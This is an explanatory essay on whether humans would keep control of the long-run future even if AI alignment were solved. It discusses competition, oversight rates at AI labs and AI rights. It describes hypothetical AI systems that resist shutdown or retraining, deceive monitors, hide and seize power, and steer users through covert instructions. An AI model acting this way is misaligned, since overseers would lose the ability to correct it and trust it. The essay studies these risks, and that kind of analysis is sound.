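# Would humans keep control of the future if AI alignment were solved?

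## What solving alignment would leave undecided

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what the people they work for want. Much of the worry about advanced AI is that developers will fail at this and build a very capable system that pursues something nobody asked for and that nobody can stop. A smaller group of researchers assumes that developers succeed and can give an AI system whatever goals they choose, and asks whether people would then keep control of the long-run future.

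Some argue that humans would lose control even if alignment were solved, because people would have commercial and moral reasons to release capable systems with many different aims, and the most capable of those systems would end up deciding what happens. Others reply that people could keep their influence through AI that acts for them, that governments could limit the competition, or that sharing control with AI would be no loss. Some of this disagreement is substantive, but some arises because people use "alignment", "control" and "compete" in different senses.

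### What counts as solved

The usual definition of alignment comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped create the method of training chatbots on human feedback. His *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) calls an AI system aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he used the more exact name, intent alignment, and gave the stock example of a system that lacks it, one that works towards a future full of paperclips while humanity wants human flourishing. The person or body that a system acts for is called its principal.

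Christiano deliberately made the definition narrow. An assistant who buys apples because he thinks his employer likes them, when she prefers oranges, is aligned but mistaken. Teaching him more about her tastes would make him a better assistant but no more aligned. The definition also doesn't specify which actions are right; an aligned system tries to work that out and, like a person, may fail. Christiano admitted that the definition is very imprecise, since it is unclear what it means for software to "try" to do something and even less clear what it means for a person to "want" something.

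The debate assumes that alignment is solved, meaning that developers can reliably give an AI system the aims they choose. This is broader than intent alignment. If developers choose "do what this person wants", the system is intent-aligned with that person, but they could also choose "increase this company's revenue", "protect this forest", or "act on your own judgement of what is best". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses the term "helper AI" for a system that does what a human supervisor has in mind and defers to that person. An autonomous AI acts on its own judgement without needing human approval.

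These systems are optimisers, which search for actions that bring about some outcome and adapt when obstacles arise. A route planner that finds a new way round a closed road is a simple example, but the worrying ones can affect much more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes the relevant capacity as acting autonomously, making and carrying out plans, and reaching long-term goals despite obstacles.

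Solving alignment would let people choose an AI system's aims, but it would not settle who chooses them or which aims they should choose. Intent alignment is a relation between a system and its principal, and the principal can be anyone. If an autocrat and his opponents each have a loyal AI assistant, both assistants are perfectly aligned even though they work against each other. People also sometimes want things that they would reject after more thought. If alignment is solved, a person who sincerely wants an AI system to answer to nobody can have one.

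An aligned system that keeps learning, or that designs its own successors, may drift toward aims that nobody chose. Christiano lists accidentally building an unaligned system among the mistakes an aligned one could make. One careful laboratory's success also would not oblige other laboratories to align their systems.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explicitly acknowledges these gaps in an essay on solving alignment for superintelligence (AI far better than any human expert at nearly every cognitive task). He counts the problem as solved once someone has built superintelligent agents, can safely use their main abilities, and has not lost control in the process. He does not require that this last forever, or even for the first few decades, or that a careful developer be able to keep up with an extremely reckless one. He grants that such a solution is not enough on its own where competitive pressure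 continues, but he hopes that whoever has one would also have safe, superhumanly able help with everything else, including governance and coordination. This is a serious reply to the pessimists, though it depends on the help arriving, and on people listening to it, before competition has settled the outcome.

### Control taken and control handed over

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Their chapter covers active loss of control, where AI systems undermine oversight, for instance by deceiving the people who monitor them or by resisting shutdown. In a footnote, they distinguish this from passive loss of control, where people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that they stop exercising control.

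The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes passive and active loss of control more fully. In the passive case, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they trust the systems and stop checking. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like, because the ones that hold back fall behind. In the active case, AI systems undermine human control, and the report distinguishes systems that somebody designed or instructed to do this from those that nobody did.

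Solving alignment would help much more in some of these cases than in others. It would remove active loss of control that nobody intended, at least for as long as the chosen aims held. It would not stop a person from ordering a capable system to resist interference and ignore all later requests, and a developer who can install any aim is better equipped to do this. Passive loss might even speed up, since people delegate more readily to systems they have good reason to trust. According to the 2025 edition, active, unintended loss had received the largest share of research attention, passive loss had received particularly little, and hardly anyone had worked on safeguards against deliberate loss. Most of the effort had therefore gone into the part of the problem that solving alignment would remove.

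Writers define loss of control differently. Carlsmith does not count a voluntary transfer of power. He uses the term only for worlds in which rogue systems, meaning systems that seek power in ways neither their users nor their designers intended, end up dominant. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses a much wider sense, arguing that people can lose varying degrees of control to AI far below superintelligence, and that the potential for this has existed for a long time. That may well be true, but a sense so wide does not separate the end of human control over the long-run future from smaller losses. The useful sense for that question lies between these two, and is that humans can no longer steer or correct what AI systems do, whether the systems undermined that control or people gave it away.

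### Butler's conjecture

The idea that people might give away control of the future is much older than computers. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, who later became a novelist, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He applied the new theory of evolution to machinery, tracing a line of descent from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

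Butler's machines come to dominate humans without ever rebelling. He proposed that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals, because people keep and improve the machines that serve them best. Each step therefore suits human interests but leaves more people spending their lives tending machines. Eventually, humans would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. Butler thought they would probably be comfortable, because the machines would still need people to build, feed and repair them. He then called for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

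Butler offered no evidence beyond the trend, and the letter is at least half a joke. His reassurance has held up less well than his warning. He predicted that the machines would be kind to people because they depended on human hands, but he conceded in passing that machines might one day reproduce without them. Still, the letter recognisably describes a passive loss of control in which no machine ever does anything its makers did not want.

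Butler returned to the theme in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Alan Turing cited the book the one time he wrote about losing control to machines. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson described rival colonists who race across the universe and burn vast resources to get ahead, although all of them would prefer a slower race. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field the phrase "the control problem" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He also warned of a future full of technological marvels with no conscious beings left to enjoy them, which he compared to a Disneyland with no children.

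### Human work and human values

Butler did not distinguish between machines doing the work and machines setting the direction, as the modern debate has to. Carlsmith separates the two with the example of a parent who hires a guard to protect the children while they sleep. The guard supplies the labour, the parent's care for the children is the value that directs it, and the children are the thing valued. One person often fills all three roles, since most people work for their own purposes and largely for their own benefit, so it is easy to forget that the roles can belong to different people.

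With advanced AI, human values might stay competitive even if human labour became almost worthless. Carlsmith thinks it very likely that, at the limit of technology, biological humans would be uncompetitive at almost every kind of work. He is unimpressed by the reply that people will always want human priests and poets, which assumes that somebody still has the money to pay them. But if each person had an AI assistant that earned money for them to spend, protected them and fought for them when necessary, human values would still direct a large share of the world's resources. Carlsmith finds this picture strange and open to many objections, but it is coherent, which is enough to show that uncompetitive human labour does not entail uncompetitive human values.

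Even if AI took over every occupation, that would establish only the claim about work and leave the claim about values open. The two may still be linked in practice, because employers and governments have reasons to listen to people whose work they need. The worry about gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, is based on that link.

Solving alignment would remove the difficulty of giving an AI system good aims, but those aims can still put the system at a competitive disadvantage. A system that refuses to lie, because its principal wants it to be honest, may lose to one that lies freely, however well engineers have aligned both.

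### The argument in steps

Put together, the case that human control would end even with alignment solved runs as follows.

1. Developers can give a capable AI system any aims they choose.
2. Some people will release capable systems with divergent aims, meaning aims that differ from one system to another or from what most people want.
3. Those systems will outperform the systems that humans supervise.
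4. Greater capability turns into lasting control over resources and decisions.
5. Therefore human control of the long-run future ends.

Premise 1 assumes that alignment is solved. This is also part of the problem here, although discussions of AI usually treat it as the happy ending. A method that can give an AI any aim can also be used to give it an unpopular one.

Premise 2 requires only "some people", and a few may be enough if premises 3 and 4 hold. The divergent aims need not be malicious or even deliberate. A developer might choose them, permit them or let them emerge by drift. One online commenter on Byrnes's essay *Four Visions of Transformative AI Success* said that people could very easily turn helper systems into autonomous ones. Byrnes agreed that this was true of dangerous autonomous systems, but replied that making good ones is a separate and harder problem.

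Premise 3 compares supervised AI with unsupervised AI, not with unaided people, who would presumably lose to AI. Another commenter in the same discussion doubted the premise, arguing that full autonomy brings no real competitive advantage if a person only has to approve big plans at a few key points.

Premise 4 requires that capability turn into power and that the power last. A brilliant adviser with no money, legal rights or army controls very little. And a weaker party can keep what it has for a very long time if territory or resources are much easier to hold than to seize.

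The argument concludes that humans would lose control, which leaves open how well they would live. Infants and retired people depend on others for nearly everything and often do well. Calling the outcome a catastrophe requires a further premise, either about what the systems in charge would do or about the value of self-government. The conclusion also becomes less likely with each uncertain premise it depends on. If premises 2, 3 and 4 each have a 70% chance of being true, given the premises before them, the chance of losing control by this route is about one in three, which is alarming but far short of inevitable.

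The camps object to different parts of the argument. Those who expect people to keep their share of influence through AI that acts for them deny premise 3, usually by relying on the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do. Those who think governments can restrain competition deny premise 2, or deny premise 4 because they think enforceable law would keep capability from becoming power. Those who would welcome sharing or ceding control can accept every step and deny only that the conclusion describes a loss.

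*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) describes other positions that fit the same scheme. People who expect AI to wipe out humanity mostly doubt that premise 1 will be true in time. People who expect AI to replace workers without overturning economics or geopolitics deny premise 4. People who expect the first developer of superintelligence to dominate the world deny premise 2, because that developer could forcibly shut down every rival programme. In that last case, the humans who held the system would control the future, and everyone else would lose control of it, as they would if an AI took over.

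## The case that competition would lead people to release AI with its own aims

In his essay on four visions of success with advanced AI, Byrnes argues that people would gain a great deal by releasing capable systems that nobody supervises. Checking an AI system's decisions takes time, so people who check less get more done and come to control more of the world's resources. If this continues long enough, supervised systems end up doing only a small part of the world's business, even if nobody wanted that.

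### From helper to autonomous AI

Byrnes describes a range of possible systems between helper AI and autonomous AI, with no sharp line separating the two. A servile system at one end does whatever wins its user's immediate approval. A system further along treats its user roughly as a parent treats a child. It asks for the user's opinion and cares about it, but overrules it when it thinks the user's long-term interest requires that. A system at the far end would manage perfectly well if it had never met a human. A developer could get from one end to the other in small steps, none of which would look like releasing an autonomous AI.

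People can also lose control of an AI system that hasn't changed, because control depends on how much the supervisor understands. If an AI gives ten thousand pages of reasons for a factory design, a manager who can't follow them is mostly just signing when she approves it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people in her position can keep nominal authority without meaningful control, and that organisations may keep them there mainly to take the blame. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had covert instructions to favour. Practice may not help, since *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI wears down the skills that oversight needs.

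Byrnes distinguished two kinds of "autonomy" in an exchange with a critic of the essay. An AI that invents a better solar cell might rent a laboratory, apply for permits, order parts and run experiments with robots, all without asking anyone, and still be doing what its supervisor had in mind. Another AI might only talk to its makers, who are religious fundamentalists, and argue them out of their faith because it has noticed a mistake in their beliefs. The second AI does far less in the world, but it is acting on its own judgement of what is best.

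Competition clearly rewards the solar-cell kind of autonomy, but it is less obvious why it would produce an AI with its own aims. The best answer in Byrnes's essay is that fast work keeps raising decisions that nobody's instructions cover. There may be no time to ask, nobody who understands the issue, or no settled human preference about a new situation. If alignment is solved, an AI could fill these gaps with a good guess at what its principal would say, and it would then be acting alone without having its own aims. This works less well when the principal has no view to guess at, or when nobody checks whether the guesses are drifting. A hurried principal may also settle for a simple target such as revenue.

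### Close supervision and full speed

Byrnes argues that people think inconsistently about helper AI. They picture it under extremely close human supervision when judging whether it would be safe, but when judging whether it could compete, they picture it thinking at enormous speed and using intuitions from vast experience. The same system may not be able to work that way while being supervised that closely.

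This is a fair complaint, and a useful way to check any proposal is to ask how many decisions the system makes in an hour and how many of them a person reads and understands. Some proposals would pass. If an AI spends a month designing a drug and a person then spends a day deciding whether to test it, the review adds little delay. An AI that trades shares or defends a computer network is a harder case, because a day's delay may decide the outcome.

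Byrnes is also "pretty confident" that once AI systems of roughly human ability are acting on their own judgement, biological humans would lose influence over the future of life from Earth within "years not decades", except for any influence the systems chose to give them. The systems might, for instance, ask people's opinion or leave them some protected space. This is his opinion, and he does not derive it from a model.

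### Two firms

Suppose two firms start with equal resources and equally good AI. One has people review every AI decision and grows 10% a year, while the other has no human review and grows 15% a year. After t years, the first firm's share of their combined resources is 1 ÷ (1 + (1.15/1.10)ᵗ). This share falls from 50% to about 29% after 20 years and about 10% after 50.

The firms never fight, and neither changes its policy. After 50 years the careful firm is 117 times its original size, but people review only a tenth of the combined business, down from half. Average supervision can therefore fall a long way without any manager deciding to supervise less.

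At these growth rates, though, the careful firm takes about a century to shrink to a 1% share. For human influence to vanish in "years not decades", the gap has to be far larger. If the firm without review doubled in size every year while the careful one still grew at 10%, the careful firm's share would fall below 10% within four years and below 1% within eight. Byrnes's timeline therefore requires either very rapid AI-driven growth or careful firms that give up and copy their rivals.

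In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds. The main analysis included 338 participants. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's own risk of a setback at the end. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it when they were behind, although this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

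The researchers found both patterns by exploring the data after their preregistered hypotheses failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, and neither did the players' general attitudes to risk. So the patterns only weakly support the idea that careful firms would copy careless ones, and a new experiment would have to confirm it.

### What the example assumes

The result depends on three assumptions: the gap in growth stays constant, neither customers nor the law rewards caution, and each firm keeps its own gains. Dropping them greatly changes the careful firm's share.

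| Change to the example | Share after 20 years | Share after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 29% | 10% |
| The gap closes after 10 years | 39% | 39% |
| The fast firm's growth rate rises by one point every year | 8% | under 0.01% |
| Caution earns the careful firm 3 extra points of growth | 41% | 29% |
| Caution earns it 5 extra points | 50% | 50% |
| The firms pool each year's growth and split it equally | 50% | 50% |

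The gap might close if better tools made review quick, or if both firms ran into a limit, such as the supply of energy, that faster decisions could not overcome. Pistillo and colleagues expect it to widen, at least inside AI companies, because a process can only run as fast as its slowest stage. Say AI does half of a job almost instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace. The job then takes half as long. If AI does 90% of it, the job goes ten times faster, and at 99% it goes a hundred times faster. A firm therefore gives up the most speed by keeping the last bits of human involvement. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It describes the speed of a single process, and a firm that makes decisions a hundred times faster will not necessarily grow a hundred times faster, since it still has to find customers and put up buildings.

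Some rewards for caution already exist in law. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) points out that company boards that delegate decisions to AI must keep some power to overrule it, and that EU law provides a right to human oversight of machine decisions. But it argues that once AI outperforms human specialists, directors could probably fulfil their duties without any human check, and that from that point of view the erosion of oversight is "just a matter of time". That seems too quick, because legislators can keep requiring human review for reasons other than accuracy. They would have to require it of every competitor, though, because review can be costly enough to defeat the purpose of using AI agents, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes.

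The risk of accidents would also give firms a reason to be careful. If skipping review gave the fast firm a 4.3% chance each year of losing everything, its expected size would be no larger than the careful firm's. But if the damage falls on the public instead of the firm that caused it, the firm still has reason to skip review.

Pooling would protect the careful firm's share, and each firm would then grow at 12.5% a year. The fast firm would have to give up 2.5 points of growth, which it might do in return for peace or legal permission to operate. But both sets of owners would soon notice that they could all earn more by moving money into the half of the business that nobody reviews. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds a similar difficulty in a model of firms that replace workers with AI. Each firm ignores the customer demand that the firms together destroy, and the race leaves both workers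 and owners worse off. In the model, a tax on automation slows this race but income support does not. The model is only an analogy, because it is about jobs and has one sector, one period and identical firms, but it suggests that sharing the gains afterwards does little to change what firms do.

### Supervision so far

AI companies are already handing work to their own systems, which gives an early indication of whether supervision falls. Pistillo and colleagues divide the process into doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do. AI now does most of the work and most of the reviewing. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, people review at most about 0.0001% of the total. OpenAI's reports imply that it escalates between 0.001% and 0.01%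 of its internal coding sessions for review. These estimates rest on figures that the companies chose to publish, and Anthropic's cover only its most-used internal platform.

People still set the broad direction of research and make the important decisions, such as whether to launch a model. Pistillo and colleagues think this may soon change. They note that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that its Claude models "lead", with people supervising and approving the results, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

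They blame competition. The figures do not establish that cause, because the reviewed share would also fall if the volume of AI work grew rapidly while the number of reviewers stayed the same. A small share also does not necessarily mean weak control. The critic who argued with Byrnes expected people to monitor perhaps 1% of what helper AI did, but pointed out that adequate checks on even that much would rule out some specific dangers. The developers would also still have the system on their own servers, where they could retrain it or switch it off. That is a good point about helper AI in general, although 0.0001% is only one ten-thousandth of 1%.

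Customers behave similarly. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can approve its actions one by one or let it proceed on its own. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let it proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people grant it more autonomy as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks off. Users reject only 3% of the agent's requests to take a single action, but 39% of the plans it proposes. Convenience and growing trust explain users' willingness to give the agent autonomy at least as well as competition does.

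People seem to stop checking single actions long before they stop checking plans, and checking plans may be enough to keep control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests that people may increasingly govern the conditions under which AI makes decisions instead of reviewing each one. This keeps delegation accountable as long as people have the knowledge and authority to challenge the results and can still correct, restrict or replace the system. That possibility is a sensible reply to the claim that supervision falls to zero. A 39% rejection rate shows that programmers are still willing to turn down an AI's plan, but it is much less clear that people would be as confident judging a plan for a new industry.

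### Many builders

Humans could also lose control without any fall in average supervision, if many people can build capable AI. When anyone with moderate resources can train a strong model or adapt an existing one, some will choose aims that others reject. A company may want profit regardless of the harm, and a general may want victory. Some people will think it wrong to keep AI as a servant.

Even if nearly all builders are responsible, the chance that at least one releases a capable system that answers to nobody rises with the number of builders. If each independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for n builders, or about 10% for ten, 63% for a hundred, and nearly 100% for a thousand. The true chance could be much lower, because builders are not independent: they live under the same laws and copy each other's safeguards.

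One release is enough only if the system can then grow faster than everyone else can contain it. Byrnes thinks it probably could if the defenders rely on helper AI, because a ruthless, power-seeking system would act without waiting for approval, unlike the defenders' systems. He calls this his biggest single reason for rejecting the helper-AI plan, though he says he is no expert and that reasonable people disagree. He is less pessimistic about a world that already contains good autonomous AI, because those systems could invent, improve and copy themselves without human help and so might match an attacker. This gives well-meaning people a reason to release autonomous AI themselves, since somebody else might release a worse one.

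Byrnes discussed defence in an earlier post, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.) The alignment researcher Seth Herd says in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that Byrnes's post concentrates on all-out attacks by misaligned systems in the near term, before societies have strengthened their computer networks, and especially on attacks that would start a nuclear war.

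Herd reaches a similar conclusion but starts with obedient systems. He argues that the people who run AGI projects like power, so they will build AGI that follows their orders. They could then try a "pivotal act", a decisive step that stops anyone else from building AGI. If progress is fairly slow, they would have to sabotage rival projects and watch for new ones. They may hesitate because this might fail or lead to nuclear war. In that case, AGI spreads to more and more owners until one orders a system to hide, improve itself and take over. Herd fears that the worst owner would move first, because decent people are slower to risk mass destruction.

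One critic replied that Herd's position was inconsistent. If the first to attack wins, a pivotal act must be feasible, because a successful attack is one. Herd agreed that the same capabilities would serve for both, but he worried that a vicious person would use them while cautious people delayed. After further discussion, he changed his forecast and said that the first groups to control AGI would probably see the danger and attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one. In either case, a human may be giving the orders at the end, so neither outcome requires an AI with its own aims.

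The first hostile system may also be too weak to win. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025) points out that an AI that expects its developers to replace or delete it may attempt a takeover even when the odds are poor. Other systems may overestimate their strength. Early attempts could therefore fail, which would give people a warning and some time to prepare. A builder who releases an AI deliberately could avoid a premature attempt by waiting until the system is stronger.

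### Binding agreements

A common reply to this argument is that capable agents would see a ruinous race coming and agree to avoid it. Humans are poor at making such agreements, but they have made enough of them to avoid destroying the world. AI systems could be better at predicting how a conflict would end and at monitoring one another, so they might be able to make binding commitments. If most of them are aligned, most would also have a reason to seek such agreements.

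This can work only if the parties want the agreement. The two firms in the example would both grow faster if neither reviewed anything, so their owners would promise to keep reviewing only if they valued human control for its own sake or feared a harm to them both. An intent-aligned AI negotiates for what its principal wants, so better negotiating skill will not produce restraint if the principal wants to win.

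Each side must also be able to see whether the other is keeping its promise. AI companies use their strongest systems internally before they release them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which everyone's research adds to a shared risk of disaster, and rivals can observe a new capability only some time after its developer has it. The longer this delay, the further a developer that breaks its promise can get before anyone reacts.

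An agreement between competitors also needs a penalty for breaking it. People who deal with each other repeatedly often keep their promises because breaking them would lose them future business. Herd describes the contest over AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others, although all would do better if they all cooperated. He thinks it would be played only once. A player who won outright would have no future dealings to lose, so the penalty would have to take effect before anyone got that far ahead. Herd thinks a handful of governments with similar values might manage this for a while, and he takes some comfort from the nuclear standoff, which the world has so far survived with nine participants. He does not think their cooperation would last indefinitely unless AI came up with methods of cooperating that no human has thought of.

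Finally, an agreement between existing systems does not bind a system trained later. The parties would have to stop newcomers from building rivals, or at least watch them closely enough to step in. Herd considers having a coalition of AGIs watch everyone, perhaps with encryption that preserves some privacy, but he does not know whether such encryption is possible. Agreements between firms or states to restrain AI development would face the same problem.

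## The case that moral concern would lead people to free AI systems

People might also release AI out of conscience, even if supervised AI kept up with every rival. Byrnes worries that a society that runs on AI servants may be wrong. Byrnes adds that even if it isn't, some people will believe it is and will try to bring about autonomous AI by campaigning, changing the law, or releasing a system on their own.

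The second version is a prediction about people, so it could come true even if no AI system ever felt anything. Humans have often ignored what they owed to others, so they might also fail to free AI systems that deserved it. Byrnes makes this prediction but doesn't hope it comes true. He dislikes the idea of creating a new intelligent species that most people don't want, although he works on how to make such a species kind in case one arrives anyway.

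Some people want autonomous AI for reasons that have little to do with its welfare. In the discussion under *Four Visions of Transformative AI Success*, one researcher said they were working towards an AI that thinks for itself and does what it judges best. It might only talk to people through a chat window, and most of them might ignore its advice at first, so change could be slow and partly under human control. Byrnes gave a different motive in the same discussion. He said that many people are wrong about important things and wouldn't ask a helper AI for its opinion, or would replace it with one that flattered them. He thinks that if humanity faces a danger it can't muddle through, the only option may be to shift power towards those with more accurate beliefs, who could be humans or autonomous AI.

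### Barnett's moral argument

Matthew Barnett argues for giving AI systems legal freedoms. If an AI has the mental capacities that justify those freedoms in a human adult, he sees no good reason to refuse them because it is made of silicon. Parents raise children knowing that the children will gain the same freedoms and may use them to become powerful. Barnett leans towards preference utilitarianism, the view that what matters morally is how far beings get what they prefer. On that view, an AI with rich and coherent preferences would matter morally even if it never felt pleasure or pain.

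Barnett asks readers to imagine parents who genetically engineer a child to exist entirely for their benefit. The law protects the child from abuse, but if she develops a wish that gets in the way, even a harmless wish to collect paperclips, her parents may replace or brainwash her. Most people would find this horrifying. Barnett thinks much alignment research treats AI in nearly the same way, and that this seems acceptable only because AI is made of a different material.

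He therefore wants capable AI systems to have the independence of adults, not just protection from abuse, which children have while still being dependents. He would extend freedoms gradually as people learn how the systems behave, restrict any that do harm, and choose the mix of freedoms and limits that is best for humans and AI together. He accepts that humans might end up with very little influence, provided they lose it peacefully.

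The genetic engineering example is persuasive largely because the brainwashing overrides something the child already wants. If alignment were solved, a developer could build a system that never wanted anything except to serve, so there would be nothing to override. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks this would still be wrong. In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (2025), he argues that a being with the moral standing of a human should have enough self-respect to refuse other people's goals when they conflict with its own interests. He thinks that designing a class of such beings to delight in serving would create masters and slaves. Confining an AI system as a precaution raises a similar problem if the system has moral status, because it may amount to imprisoning a person. For anyone who agrees with Schwitzgebel, solving alignment strengthens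 his objection, because it makes perfectly willing servants possible.

### Care without power

This argument applies only to AI systems that have moral status, and nobody knows how to tell which ones do. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) points out that philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is enough for moral status or whether a being must also be able to feel pleasure or pain. Scientists also have competing theories of how consciousness arises, and some theorists call it an illusion. People who want to treat AI decently will therefore reach different conclusions about the same system.

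Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, advises withholding rights from AI systems for decades. A good reason for caution is that AI can copy itself. A country that gives the vote to a million immigrants knows roughly how many voters it will have next year, but an AI with the vote could become a million voters overnight. But if the systems can suffer, decades of delay could allow an enormous amount of suffering.

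Moral concern for AI systems need not conflict sharply with human control, because a duty to care for a being need not include a duty to give it power. Laws against cruelty protect cows without giving them land or votes. Salib and Goldstein describe similar protections for AI, which they call basic negative rights. An AI might have a right not to be deleted, or not to have its goals changed without its consent, while its owner could still make it work all day on whatever the owner liked.

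Barnett would answer that this treats a capable adult as a child. He has a point, because an AI, unlike a cow, might make very good use of a vote and a bank account. Even the modest package would take some control away from people, because deletion and retraining are two of the main ways to correct an AI system. A law that banned cruelty but still allowed owners to pause or retrain their systems would preserve more control. So people could take AI welfare seriously without releasing any systems to pursue their own aims, although some of them would think this didn't go far enough.

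### How an AI could come to answer to nobody

A reader asked Barnett how AI systems that follow nobody's intentions would come to exist. He replied that developers might try to align a system but give it goals slightly different from the ones they intended. The assumption that alignment is solved rules out this answer but not his others.

An AI could be perfectly loyal to somebody who no longer exists. If a billionaire dies, an AI that served his interests might keep doing what it thinks he would have wanted, and it might resist anyone who tried to shut it down or transfer it to a new owner, because that would get in the way. A similar problem could arise while the owner is alive. If a woman's values change greatly between the ages of 30 and 60, an AI loyal to her younger self may treat the older woman as a different person and overrule her. The AI's own aims could also change while hers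 stayed the same.

A developer who can choose any aim could prevent this by choosing "do what she wants now, and after her death obey whoever she names". But some owners would prefer an AI that keeps following their own wishes after they die. People already set up charitable trusts to stop their heirs from spending the money on something else, and a rich man who distrusts his children might want an AI that ignores them forever, which solved alignment would let him have. This route therefore requires an owner who is careless or who deliberately seeks control after death. If enough people own capable AI, it would be surprising if there were no such owner.

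People could also create independent AI on purpose, because they value its independence. Barnett compares this to having children. Most parents hope their children will grow up with goals of their own rather than become obedient servants, and some people may feel the same way about AI.

The comparison with children explains well why people might free AI systems, but it is a poor guide to what would happen afterwards. Children take about 20 years to grow up, can't copy themselves, and share most of their instincts with other people, while an AI might share none of those instincts. Byrnes considers the instincts the important part. He says he would feel trust and affinity towards an AI whose drives overlapped with the nobler human social instincts, just as he does towards the next generation, without knowing what either would do with the world.

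A freed AI would also need money to pay for the computers it runs on. Barnett's questioner doubted it would get much. Few people would give fortunes to AI. A government could offer it a basic income, but anyone could then bankrupt the state by creating more claimants, so the state would have to decide which systems people could create. An AI could work for wages, but if AI workers were plentiful, their wages would probably fall to the cost of running them. Humans might not earn much by then either, but they would start with all the wealth.

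Barnett replied that most freed slaves also started with almost nothing and had to earn their living. The first free AI systems would enter a labour market in which workers are scarce and fairly well paid, and regulation might keep new AI workers scarce for longer. He suggested, for example, that if GPT-4o, a chatbot that OpenAI released in 2024, had owned itself, it might have earned $20 a month, enough to pay for its hosting.

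Freeing an AI system would make it independent but hardly powerful. A thousand freed systems that spent everything they earned on staying switched on would not threaten anyone's control of the future. Moral concern could explain why people release AI with its own aims, but those systems would still need to get rich or win political support before they could decide what happens.

### What freedom would cost if alignment were easy

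Barnett also makes a practical argument for giving AI systems legal freedoms, which he sees as a precaution with little downside. If alignment turns out to be hard, the freedoms would give misaligned systems a peaceful way to pursue their goals, and so less reason to deceive people or rebel. If it turns out to be easy, people would lose very little, because aligned systems could give their income to the people they are aligned with.

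The second half of the argument works if every free system is aligned, but some developers may choose aims that lead a system to keep its income. Suppose that AI systems own wealth and earn 10% a year on it. Systems that give all their income to people hold 99% of the wealth, and independent systems with their own aims hold the other 1%. People spend half of what they receive and invest the rest, while the independent systems reinvest everything. The independent systems' share then rises from 1% to about 9% after 50 years and 51% after 100.

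The independent systems' share would stay at 1% if people invested all their income instead, or if those systems spent half of theirs on whatever they cared about. The danger comes from systems that save a larger fraction of their income than people do, because even a small initial share of wealth can then grow large over time. A tax on AI wealth could prevent this, as long as the systems couldn't avoid it or persuade the government to repeal it.

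Owning an AI also differs legally from receiving gifts from one. An owner whose AI starts to keep its income can take the money back or retrain the system, but if the AI is legally free, she can only ask it for the money. Freeing AI systems would therefore cost owners little while the systems kept giving them the income, but it would remove the owners' protection if the systems stopped.

### Rights as a way to keep the peace

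Salib and Goldstein, a lawyer and a philosopher, also want AI to have rights, but their purpose is to protect humans. They consider AI that is about as capable as people and has goals people don't share, so they don't assume alignment is solved. Under present law, such an AI would be its developer's property. The developer would want to replace it with a better-behaved system, and the AI would have a strong reason to resist.

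The model is a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 points. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack, even though both would be better off if neither did.

Basic negative rights might prevent this by making obedience less bad for the AI. Salib and Goldstein suppose that people continue to exploit the AI, but that the law makes them treat it well enough for it to get 1,500 points while they get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, and people prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. But this peace is fragile. Suppose attackers lost more by attacking, so that a successful attack on a passive victim gained them 3,999 points instead of 5,000. The AI would need more than 1,000 points to prefer obedience and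 people would need more than 3,000 to prefer exploitation, but there would be only 3,999 to share. The AI might also doubt the promise, because treating it better leaves people with less, and they could change the law later.

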